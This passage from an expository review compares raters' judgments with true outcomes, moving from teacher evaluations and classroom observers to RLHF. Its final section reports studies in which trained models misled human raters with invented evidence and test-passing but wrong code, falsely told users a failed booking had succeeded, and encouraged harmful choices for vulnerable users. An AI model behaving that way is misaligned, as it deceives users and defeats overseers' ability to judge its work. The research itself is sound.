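Those three studies relied on universities that assign students to teachers in required courses. Warnick and colleagues wanted a method that would work where students choose their teachers. They compared students who had previously taken similar courses, and found that at Purdue this removed most of the bias that conventional adjustments left.

The groups their method produced look sensible. Among students taking Calculus 3 at Purdue, for example, it separated those who had mostly taken computer science from those who had mostly taken engineering. The two groups had nearly identical grades in the previous semester, so adjusting for grades alone would have treated them as alike, but they tended to have different teachers. The main analysis leaves out the roughly 30 percent of students who had no close match, although including them made little difference.

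The team applied the method to the 33 Texas universities and found large differences between teachers. Besides the 0.13 grade points mentioned earlier, a difference of one standard deviation in teachers' value-added for earnings corresponded to a 17 percent difference in students' later pay.

The Texas earnings estimate is surprisingly large compared with the one from Bocconi, where even the gap between the best and worst teacher was only 1.4 percent of the entry wage. This is partly because Braga and colleagues calculated the wage effect from the effect on grades, while the Texas estimate includes everything else a teacher might change, such as whether students graduate or which field they enter. The Texas estimate could also include some remaining selection bias.

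Texas Tech University publishes its student evaluations, so Warnick and colleagues could compare them with the value-added of about 3,000 teachers there. They combined the questions into three scores and standardized all the measures.

| Average student rating of | Value-added in next-semester grades | Value-added in earnings | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| the instructor | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
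| the teaching | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| the course | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

All three ratings had a small positive relation with later grades. The 95 percent interval for the teaching score runs from about 0.06 to 0.15, so the relation is unlikely to be due to chance. The relation with earnings was close to zero. Its interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.04, which rules out all but a very weak relation, at least before correcting for noise in the estimates.

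Ratings were more closely related to lenient grading, measured as how far a teacher's average grades exceeded those of colleagues teaching the same subject at the same level. Because this measure doesn't adjust for differences between students, a teacher with unusually good students will look lenient even if the grades are fair. The figures of 0.16 and 0.17 therefore don't show that teachers can raise their ratings by grading leniently. The Naval Academy's separate exam marks are better evidence about leniency.

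Texas Tech appears to use the ratings when deciding which teachers to keep. Among teachers on short-term or flexible contracts, those rated one standard deviation higher were 4 percentage points more likely to teach there the following year. Those in the bottom 5 percent were much less likely to return than those just above them. Neither kind of value-added significantly predicted who stayed. Warnick and colleagues estimate that if universities based these decisions on value-added in earnings instead, the average student would earn about 2.7 percent more. That projection assumes the earnings estimates are accurate enough to use on individual teachers.

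### Why the studies disagree

Kornell and Hausman's 2016 review, *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, drew heavily on the Air Force and Bocconi studies. It concluded that ratings rise with student performance in the current course but fall with performance in later ones, and suggested desirable difficulties as a possible reason. The two newer studies suggest that this conclusion is too general.

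| Study | How students got their teachers | Later outcome | Relation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West | Random assignment | Grades in required follow-on courses | Negative |
| Braga and colleagues | Random assignment | Grades in other compulsory courses | Negative |
| Insler and colleagues | Nearly random assignment | Grades in the next course of a sequence | Negative, but positive after allowing for difficulty |
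| Warnick and colleagues | Students' own choice, with adjustment | Next-semester grades | Slightly positive |
| Warnick and colleagues | Students' own choice, with adjustment | Earnings | About zero |

Part of the difference probably comes from the outcome each study measured. Engineering courses at the Air Force Academy depend directly on calculus, so a teacher who neglected a difficult topic could noticeably hurt students' results there. A Texas student's average for the next semester may include history and biology, where the same gap would hardly matter. The average would still reflect better study habits or a switch to easier courses. De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange note that knowledge also carries over between college courses. Calculus, for example, helps in microeconomics and physics, so it is hard to credit a particular skill to one teacher.

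Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari later linked Bocconi's records to Italian tax data in *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*. They found only a mild positive correlation between teachers' effects on grades and their effects on earnings. A rating could therefore predict one reasonably well and the other poorly.

The rules for teaching and grading may also affect whether the correlation is positive or negative. The Air Force Academy and Bocconi fix the syllabus and the exam, so teachers can't differ much in what they cover. They can still differ in how hard they make students think and how closely they prepare them for the test, which are the differences most likely to make ratings and later learning diverge. At an ordinary university, teachers often plan their own courses, and some do it badly. Students can notice a disorganised course, and it probably also hurts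 their later results. This would make the correlation more positive, as in the earlier example where teachers differed more in clarity than in how much they demanded. None of the four studies tested this explanation directly.

Air Force teachers see the exam questions before their students do, which makes narrow preparation easier. This could also explain why good results in the current course carried over at the Naval Academy but apparently not at the Air Force Academy. However, the two findings may not conflict, since the Air Force interval is wide enough to include gains that carry over completely.

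The Texas result is by far the most precise but also the most exposed to selection bias. Self-selection that the adjustment missed could produce a correlation of 0.10 even if the teachers had no effect. Random assignment protects the Air Force and Bocconi studies from that problem, but they compare far fewer teachers, and the Air Force study's estimation method probably exaggerates the negative relation.

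Noise in the Texas value-added estimates also weakens their correlation with ratings. If the estimates' reliability were only 0.4, correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.10 to about 0.16. Even then, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the higher value-added in later grades only about 55 percent of the time, so a committee that chose between them by ratings would do little better than chance. At a university like Bocconi, it would do worse than chance.

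### Ratings after graduation

In each of these studies, students might have rated their teachers differently if they had known what would happen later. A student who resented a demanding Calculus I teacher could come to appreciate that teacher halfway through an engineering degree. If many students changed their minds like this, universities could get better ratings by collecting them later.

In a 1980 study, Overall and Marsh asked the same students to rate courses at the end of term and again at least a year after graduation. Across 100 classes, the two sets of average ratings correlated at about 0.83, and the typical rating hardly changed. If each set of averages had a reliability of 0.9, noise alone would limit the correlation to 0.90. The graduates therefore ranked their teachers in nearly the same order as before.

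Defenders of student ratings can reasonably cite this result against the claim that students mark demanding teachers down in the moment and regret it later. A mood caused by rain or a hard week before an exam shouldn't last until after graduation. The result also suggests that ratings measure something stable about how students experienced a course.

The agreement between graduates' ratings and their original ones doesn't show that the original ratings were right about learning. Graduates may have remembered their first opinion and repeated it. They also still lacked most of the evidence, because you can tell very little about an earlier teacher from one student's later grades.

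A stronger test would give graduates the information they lacked and then ask them to rate their teachers again. A university with common exams could tell them how each Calculus I teacher's former students did in Calculus II, compared with similar students of other teachers.

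## Trained classroom observers compared with pupils' achievement gains

American school districts send trained adults to watch lessons and score them using written descriptions of what each score requires. These scores predict pupils' learning only weakly, and in the largest study they did about as well as a questionnaire filled in by the pupils. University students, by contrast, rate their teachers without any training, and nobody checks whether two students mean the same thing by "effective". If their ratings fail because students are inexperienced or the questions are vague, trained observers should predict learning much better than student ratings do.

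### How an observer scores a lesson

An observation instrument divides teaching into separate items and describes what low and high scores look like. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) can be used for any subject. Every 15 minutes, the observer scores 12 items from 1 to 7, including how warm the classroom is, how well the teacher manages behaviour and how far class discussion builds understanding. The Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) applies only to mathematics, and the observer scores its 13 items from 1 to 3 every 7.5 minutes. An hour's lesson therefore produces 48 scores on CLASS and 104 on MQI.

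On one MQI item, observers rate how well the teacher deals with pupils' errors. Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. A teacher who says "find a common denominator first" has corrected only the procedure and might get a low score. A teacher who draws both fractions, so that the pupil can see why the answer can't be smaller than 1/2, has addressed the misunderstanding and should score higher.

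The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which the Gates Foundation funded, trained about 900 observers on five instruments, including CLASS and a short version of MQI. According to the project's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012), training took 17 to 25 hours. Trainees watched examples of each level of performance, practised, and scored videos that experts had already scored. To pass on CLASS, a trainee had to come within one point of the expert on at least 70 percent of the scores. On average, 77 percent of trainees passed within two attempts, and the project rejected the rest.

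Observers also took a short test at the start of every shift. About 10 percent failed on a typical day and could not score videos until they passed. Supervisors mixed in unidentified pre-scored videos to catch observers whose standards had drifted.

All these checks measure agreement with experts. To find out whether the scores also predicted learning, the project needed test results.

### How many lessons and observers it takes

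Nearly 3,000 teachers in six US school districts volunteered for the project. The main analysis of observations used 7,491 videos of 1,333 teachers in grades 4 to 8, where most pupils are between 9 and 14. The teachers recorded the lessons in the 2009–10 school year.

A single score gave little information about a teacher. Depending on the instrument, consistent differences between teachers explained only 14 to 37 percent of the variation in scores. The same teacher's lessons varied considerably, and two observers often disagreed about the same lesson. Few observers were consistently harsh or lenient, so adjusting for each observer's average would not have solved the problem.

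Averaging scores over more lessons and observers makes them more reliable, just as adding students does for a value-added estimate. On the Framework for Teaching, a widely used general instrument, differences between teachers explained 37 percent of the variation in single scores. If the rest were independent noise, the earlier shrinkage formula would give a reliability of 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.63/4), or 0.70, for four lessons, each scored by a different observer. The project's estimate was slightly lower, at 0.67, probably because some of the remaining variation, such as the effect of having a particular class, doesn't average out.

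Suppose perfectly reliable observation scores would correlate with teachers' true value-added at 0.3. Scores from one observer watching one lesson, which have a reliability of 0.37, would then correlate at 0.3 × √0.37, or 0.18, and scores from four observers watching four lessons would correlate at 0.25. Adding observations reduces noise in the scores but doesn't change how strongly the qualities in the rubric are related to learning, so the correlation could not rise above 0.3.

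### What observations and pupil surveys predicted

The project found that scores on all five instruments were positively related to pupils' achievement gains. Guarino and Stacy (2012), in *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, called the relation weak. They quote correlations of 0.12 to 0.34 in mathematics and 0.09 to 0.12 in English between these scores and teachers' underlying value-added, meaning value-added after an allowance for noise. At those correlations, the higher-scoring of two teachers would have the higher value-added 53 to 61 percent of the time.

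The project also asked pupils how far they agreed with statements about their teacher, for example that the teacher finds another way to explain things pupils don't understand. Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, compared how well each 2009–10 measure predicted the same teachers' value-added in 2008–09. They predicted an earlier year so that they could keep the 2010–11 results for a separate test. The correlations below come from the shares of variation they report. Each prediction also used the teacher's experience and whether the teacher had a master's degree.

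| Measure from 2009–10 | Mathematics, grades 4–5 | Mathematics, grades 6–8 | English, grades 4–5 | English, grades 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson observations | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Pupil survey | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Value-added | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Observers' ratings predicted achievement gains better than pupils' ratings did in the middle school grades, and slightly worse in the elementary grades. This is surprising if raters' problem is a lack of expertise, but pupils' greater exposure may make up for their lack of training. They had spent much of the year in the classroom, while the observers had seen only four lessons. Averaging over a whole class also removes much of the noise in individual pupils' answers.

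Observation scores added almost nothing to the prediction in mathematics once it included earlier value-added. The coefficient on the observation score fell from 0.11 to 0.04 in the elementary grades and from 0.09 to about zero in middle school. In middle school English, where value-added was a poor predictor, observation scores still improved the prediction.

This comparison favours value-added because the predictor and the outcome come from the same state tests. A teacher who is good at preparing pupils for those tests will do well on both. The team gave some pupils two further tests, one on mathematical concepts and one requiring written answers about a reading passage. For each unit of gain that the combined measures predicted on the state test, pupils gained about 0.7 units on the other tests. Most of the predicted advantage was therefore not specific to the state test.

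### Random assignment in 2010–11

Schools don't spread pupils evenly among teachers. In the MET schools, some teachers got the highest-scoring pupils year after year. A well-prepared class can make a lesson look better to an observer, and can also raise the teacher's value-added score if the statistical adjustments don't fully account for that preparation. The two measures would then agree even if neither measured good teaching.

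To rule this out, Kane and colleagues used the 2009–10 data to predict how much each teacher would raise achievement. For the 2010–11 school year, schools drew up class lists, and analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, randomly assigned the lists among 1,181 teachers in grades 4 to 8. Each teacher was grouped with at least one other who taught the same subject and grade in the same school.

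Many pupils ended up with a teacher other than the one assigned, because some pupils moved, some teachers changed grades, and some schools ignored the assignments. The share of pupils who stayed with their assigned teacher all year ranged from 66 percent in Dallas to 27 percent in Memphis. As a result, assigning a pupil to a teacher whose predicted effect was 0.10 standard deviations higher raised the predicted effect of the pupil's actual teacher by only 0.0293 standard deviations on average.

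The team allowed for this by dividing one effect of the assignment by another:

coefficient = effect on pupils' achievement / effect on the actual teacher's predicted effectiveness

If pupils assigned to the better teacher scored 0.028 standard deviations higher, the coefficient would be 0.028/0.0293, or about 0.96. As in the Purdue test, a coefficient of 1 means that the actual differences were as large as predicted.

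| Measures used for the prediction | Coefficient | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 0.96 | 0.71 to 1.20 |
| Value-added only | 1.15 | 0.86 to 1.44 |
| Observations only | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.38 |
| Pupil survey only | 0.94 | 0.33 to 1.55 |

All four intervals exclude zero, so teachers with better observation scores caused their pupils to learn more. The evidence for observers is stronger in one respect than the evidence for university students' ratings, which were negatively related to later grades in two studies that used random assignment.

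A coefficient near 1 means only that the predictions were about the right size on average, so individual predictions could still be inaccurate. Predictions based on observations also differed little between teachers. In elementary mathematics, a difference of one point on the four-point observation scale predicted a difference of just 0.11 standard deviations in achievement. Few teachers' averages would have been a full point apart, because most lessons scored in the middle of the scale. Even when all three measures were combined, some teachers predicted to be in the bottom tenth had classes that gained more than the classes of teachers predicted to do better.

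The experiment also could not compare teachers in different schools, because pupils stayed in the same school. Teachers' jobs did not depend on their observation scores, but in a district that uses observations to decide pay or dismissal, teachers might prepare special lessons for the observer, which could weaken the relation between scores and learning. For this reason, the MET project advised districts to keep checking their observation scores against achievement gains.

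### What principals know

Principals are less formally calibrated than trained observers, but they have years of informal evidence about their own staff. Jacob and Lefgren (2008) asked elementary school principals in one US district to rate their teachers, including on how well they raised achievement, and compared the ratings with the teachers' value-added scores. Principals could generally identify the teachers who produced the largest and smallest gains, but were much worse at distinguishing between those in the middle. The correlation was roughly 0.3 after correction for noise.

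Part of this pattern would appear even if principals judged every teacher equally well. Kane and colleagues put the standard deviation of true teacher effects in mathematics at about 0.17. If those effects follow a bell curve, teachers at the 10th and 90th percentiles differ by 0.44 standard deviations of pupil achievement, while teachers at the 40th and 60th differ by 0.09. A principal whose judgments were fairly imprecise could detect the first difference and miss the second. Such ratings might be adequate for identifying teachers who need urgent help, but a poor basis for ranking a whole staff or setting small differences in pay.

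Principals also rated male teachers and teachers without tenure lower than those teachers' value-added justified. But principals' overall ratings predicted parents' later requests for teachers better than value-added did. Principals apparently noticed things that parents cared about but achievement tests did not measure.

Familiarity with a teacher may make an observer's ratings more consistent. Hardy and Kim cite a 2013 MET study by Ho and Kane, which found that school administrators' ratings of lessons were 12 to 25 percent more reliable than other teachers' ratings. Administrators from the teacher's own school were 18 percent more reliable than outside administrators. This doesn't necessarily make their ratings more accurate, because an observer who already has an opinion of a teacher can apply it to every lesson. The scores would then be consistent even if the opinion were wrong. For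 this reason, the MET project wanted observers with no connection to the teacher to score some of the lessons.

### Whether value-added is a good enough criterion

All these comparisons treat value-added as the standard. If value-added measured only skill at test preparation, or the luck of getting ambitious pupils, an observer who disagreed with it might be right about the quality of the teaching.

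The best-known evidence for value-added measures comes from Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), who linked the school records of more than a million children to their later tax records. Pupils whose teacher in a single grade had value-added one standard deviation higher were 0.8 percentage points more likely to attend college at age 20 and earned about 1.3 percent more at 28. The effect on each pupil is modest, but a class of 25 benefits, and a teacher has a new class every year.

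The team tested for selection bias with the same kind of test as the Texas study, checking how a grade's scores changed when teachers switched schools or grades. The coefficient was about 0.97, meaning that scores changed almost as much as predicted.

Rothstein repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and got the same results. He then found that when a grade gained a stronger teacher, it often gained pupils who were already better prepared. When he adjusted for pupils' scores in the previous year, the coefficient fell to between 0.8 and 0.9. He also found that the estimated effects on later outcomes depended on which background factors he adjusted for, and judged these estimates too weak to support strong conclusions.

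Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that this adjustment introduces its own bias. A teacher who moves up a grade, for example, may have taught the same pupils the year before, so the previous year's scores partly reflect that teacher's work. The MET experiment can't settle the dispute, because the interval for its combined measure includes both sides' figures.

When value-added is used to judge observers, the size of its bias matters less than whether observers' scores share it. If value-added overstates every difference between teachers by 15 percent, its correlation with observation scores doesn't change. But if teachers with unusually motivated pupils get both higher value-added and higher observation scores, the correlation will be too high. Random assignment removes this problem within schools, so the MET results remain good evidence that observers recognise real differences between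 teachers.

Rothstein's objection about later outcomes is more serious for anyone who wants to use test scores as a proxy for adult success. Test scores also miss some of what teachers do. *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* (Blazar, 2018) used random assignment to show that teachers affect how pupils report behaving in class. Teachers' effects on such outcomes were only weakly related to their effects on test scores. An observer who gives high scores to a calm, happy classroom may therefore judge achievement gains poorly while still being good at judging something else that parents want.

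### Language models as classroom observers

Trained observers are expensive, and a language model can read a transcript in seconds. Hardy and Kim tested whether such models could score lessons in the observers' place, using lessons with both expert scores and value-added estimates. The data came from a National Center for Teacher Effectiveness study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics teachers in four US districts. In that study, 63 MQI observers and 19 CLASS observers had scored the lessons from video.

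Hardy and Kim gave 16 language models transcripts of parts of these lessons and asked for scores on the same items. They tried three prompts: plain instructions, instructions to reason step by step, and instructions with extra detail from the rubric. The main analysis covered four items: behaviour management, instructional dialogue, precise mathematical language, and dealing with pupils' errors.

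The models' scores agreed with each other more than with the experts' scores. Each model's scores for different items were also more strongly correlated than the experts' were. A model that gave a teacher a high score for handling errors tended to give high scores for discussion and behaviour management too. Hardy and Kim infer that the models share a general impression of good teaching, probably picked up from similar training text, and apply it whatever the item is meant to measure.

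They then used Kendall's tau to check whether lessons with higher scores came from teachers with higher value-added. Models whose scores were closer to the experts' showed no stronger correlation with value-added, and in many cases a weaker one. A developer who chose a model for its agreement with experts could therefore pick one that was worse at finding the teachers whose pupils learned most.

| Aspect of teaching | Experts' tau with value-added (lower limit of 90 percent interval) | Models' average tau with adjusted value-added (confidence interval) |
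|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | 0.07 (0.06) | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.29) |
| Instructional dialogue | 0.02 (0.003) | −0.14 (−0.21 to −0.07) |
| Precise mathematical language | 0.12 (0.10) | −0.18 (−0.23 to −0.13) |
| Dealing with pupils' errors | 0.02 (0.001) | −0.23 (−0.28 to −0.18) |

Ignoring ties, the lesson with the higher score came from the teacher with the higher value-added in 56 percent of pairs for the experts' best result, but in only 32 percent for the models' worst. Reversing the models' scores in that case would have given a better prediction.

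The two columns aren't directly comparable. For the models' figures, Hardy and Kim first removed the part of value-added they could attribute to the district, the pupils, the school, the time of year and the teacher's own experience and mathematical knowledge. This reduces noise, but it may also remove some real quality, since knowledgeable teachers may get better results because of what they know. The direction was the same without the adjustment, with the typical model having a tau of about −0.15 for dealing with errors.

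Models that reason at length before answering did no better. DeepSeek-R1, for example, showed no measurable improvement over DeepSeek-V3.1, which is built on the same base, in agreement with either experts or pupils' gains. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help either. Ratings from some smaller or older models agreed slightly more with pupils' gains, apparently because they didn't follow the rubric and instead reflected superficial features of the transcript that happened to go with higher gains.

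### Why combining models made the scores worse

Averaging several observers makes human scores more useful, so Hardy and Kim tried combining models. One method gave more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge. In scores for dealing with pupils' errors, it lowered the median tau from about −0.15 to −0.28. Another method used only the lessons on which three models gave identical scores. In scores for behaviour management, it produced tau values below −0.2.

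Averaging several models' scores makes them more reliable, as it does for human observers, but if the models share an impression of good teaching that is negatively correlated with learning, averaging also strengthens that negative correlation. Suppose half of the variation in each model's scores comes from this shared impression, which correlates with learning at −0.3. A single model's scores will correlate with learning at −0.3 × √0.5, or −0.21. Averaging four models removes much of their separate noise, and the correlation becomes −0.27.

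Hardy and Kim also examined where the errors came from. They put each score and the teacher's value-added on a common scale, squared the difference, and divided the variation in these squared errors among the model, the prompt, the item, the transcript and combinations of the four. The largest shares, and the share from each of the four alone, were as follows.

| Source of variation in the error | Median share | 95 percent interval |
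|---|---|---|
| Model | 7% | 2% to 18% |
| Prompt | 2% | 0% to 58% |
| Item | 8% | 1% to 62% |
| Transcript | 2% | 0% to 3% |
| Model, item and transcript in combination | 19% | 5% to 23% |
| Model, prompt and transcript in combination | 14% | 4% to 17% |
| Everything in combination, plus noise | 24% | 6% to 29% |

They conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15 percent of the error, though the wide intervals for prompt and item make that figure uncertain. In a seven-item version that recorded whether each score was too high or too low, everything involving the model or the prompt added up to about 56 percent, but much of that depended on the particular lesson. Switching models would change many individual scores, but a school could not expect the new scores to be consistently better.

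About 59 percent of the variation in the experts' errors came from the item or from the combination of item and lesson, and none came from some observers being generally harsher than others. This suggests that dropping or rewriting the items that don't track learning would improve human observation. For the models, the corresponding share was only about 15 percent, so changing the rubric would probably help less.

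Several features of the study limit how far these results apply. Even an excellent judge would show a small tau, because the study compares ratings of single lessons with a whole year's learning. Hardy and Kim compare the task to predicting a baseball pitcher's results for a season from a few innings. The relation between the experts' own scores and learning was barely above zero on two of the four items, and their scores for dealing with errors failed two of seven checks for a dependable signal. All the models read the same transcripts, so the intervals may understate how much the results would change with other classrooms.

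Observers could see the pupils' faces and the board, while the models had only text. That probably made the models' task harder. Hardy and Kim don't think it explains the negative results, because they also tested smaller language models from earlier work to check whether the task was possible from transcripts alone. The lessons covered only mathematics in two grades, and the 16 models predate the current generation. The transcripts, expert scores and value-added estimates come from public sources, so researchers can run the same comparison on newer models.

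## Training experiments that compare AI preference labels with true outcomes

Studies of teachers mostly test whether raters can judge teaching as it is, but training an AI system on preference labels changes the system so that its outputs score well. Ratings that predict the quality of a system's ordinary outputs may stop doing so after training, because training reinforces anything raters like, including faults that were too rare to matter when someone first checked the ratings. Researchers have tested this on tasks with known answers.

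### How optimisation can undo a valid rating

Suppose a language model writes three kinds of letter appealing a parking fine. Plain letters ask for leniency, careful letters cite the right rule, and bluffing letters cite an impressive rule that doesn't apply.

| Kind of letter | Share before training | Rating out of 10 | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 4 | 40% |
| Careful | 39% | 7 | 70% |
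| Bluffing | 1% | 9 | 10% |

Across these letters, the rating correlates at 0.86 with the chance of winning. A researcher who followed up 200 of them would see about two bluffing letters and could reasonably conclude that the ratings are valid.

RLHF then makes highly rated letters more common, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training works perfectly, the result is

new share = old share × exp(rating / p) / total

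where p is the strength of the penalty and the total makes the shares add up to 1.

| | Bluffing letters | Average rating | Appeals won | Correlation between rating and chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 5.2 | 51% | 0.86 |
| Strong penalty (p = 2) | 5% | 6.4 | 60% | 0.39 |
| Weak penalty (p = 0.5) | 58% | 8.2 | 35% | −0.99 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces plain letters with careful ones, and drivers win more appeals. With a weak penalty, bluffing letters become the most common kind, and drivers do worse than before training. The raters' opinion of each kind of letter never changes, and a developer who watched only the average rating would see steady improvement.

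*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this idea by defining a *correlated proxy* as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the behaviour of a base system. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base system. By this definition, the weak penalty leads to reward hacking, because 35 percent is below the base system's 51 percent, and the strong penalty does not. Laidlaw and colleagues found reward hacking in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. In the traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving, but it stopped being one when they trained self-driving cars to maximise it.

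They also prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. The penalty has to be stronger when the original correlation is weaker, so a developer needs some evidence about true outcomes to know how hard they can safely train. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

### Real raters and known answers

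Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model affected real human raters. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

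For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, by writing two or three simple tests. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

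The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and weren't told whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
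|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape model behaviour, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model.

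The raters' error rate of 58.5 percent on a choice between two answers means that reversing their verdicts would have made them more accurate. But they were wrong more than 40 percent of the time even before the model's training, so three minutes with a long passage had never been enough for them to judge reliably. Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the decline, since raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

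The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which those programs often passed. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests but failed the rater's first one.

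### A dispute about the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that training had cut the passages shown to the model so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

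Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. When they used the newer model but cut the passages as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but not all of the difference between the two experiments.

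*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from members of the original team, who said that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Lack of time is a realistic problem, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

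Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. Training had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Still, the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

The original experiment remains good evidence that people can become worse at judging a system after it is trained, since real raters approved many more wrong answers, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF causes this. The rerun also suggests a remedy, because training improved correctness when the reward model could see the passage.

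### Training on the approval of simulated users

Companies can also train models on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up, which costs them nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this using language models to play the users. The experiments started from a version of Llama 3 that had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and had already been through safety training.

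In one task, the assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant often told users that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might give that conversation a thumbs-up and only later learn that they had no booking. In other tasks, the assistant learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement, to play down the risks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

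The team then changed the therapy task so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Ratings could therefore predict good outcomes well across users as a whole and still reward harm to the most vulnerable, so researchers need to test validity separately for different groups of users.

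Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped falsely reporting success and started discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

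No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. The study shows what training can do if some users reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how many users do so. The team found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing raters the outcome before they rate would fix the problem. It was published in Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2026. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulator predicts what would probably happen after each of two conversations, and the rater sees those outcomes before choosing between them. A rating given after the rater has seen a real or simulated outcome is called a *hindsight rating*.

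The theory compares two ways to value a conversation. Let s stand for the relevant facts, such as whether a television plays 3D films, and z for the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy. U(s, z) is how well things turn out on average if the facts are s and the user acts on z. Then

foresight value = sum over all possible s of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over all possible s of P(s) × U(s, z)

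Here b(s | z) is the probability that the user gives to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability that the simulator gives to it. In both formulas, an assistant can raise the value by helping the user make a better purchase. In the foresight formula, it can also raise the value by making the user too optimistic. The hindsight formula closes off that second route, provided the simulator doesn't see the conversation. (Lang and colleagues' raters were mistaken about what an AI had already done, while these raters are mistaken about what will happen next.)

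In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Televisions A ($1,807) and B ($1,475) could, but the shop didn't specify whether television C ($953) could. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said that all three played 3D films, and the customer chose C. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings said that C's 3D capability was unspecified, and the customer chose B.

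Liang and colleagues score a purchase as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the customer's requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that C plays 3D films. If it does, buying C scores 1 and buying B scores 953/1,475, or 0.65. If it doesn't, buying C scores −1 and buying B scores 1. A customer who believes the false claim is certain that C is suitable, while one who hears the honest answer knows the chance is 20 percent.

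| Advice and purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, customer buys C | 1.00 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.60 |
| Honest answer, customer buys B | 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.93 | 0.93 |

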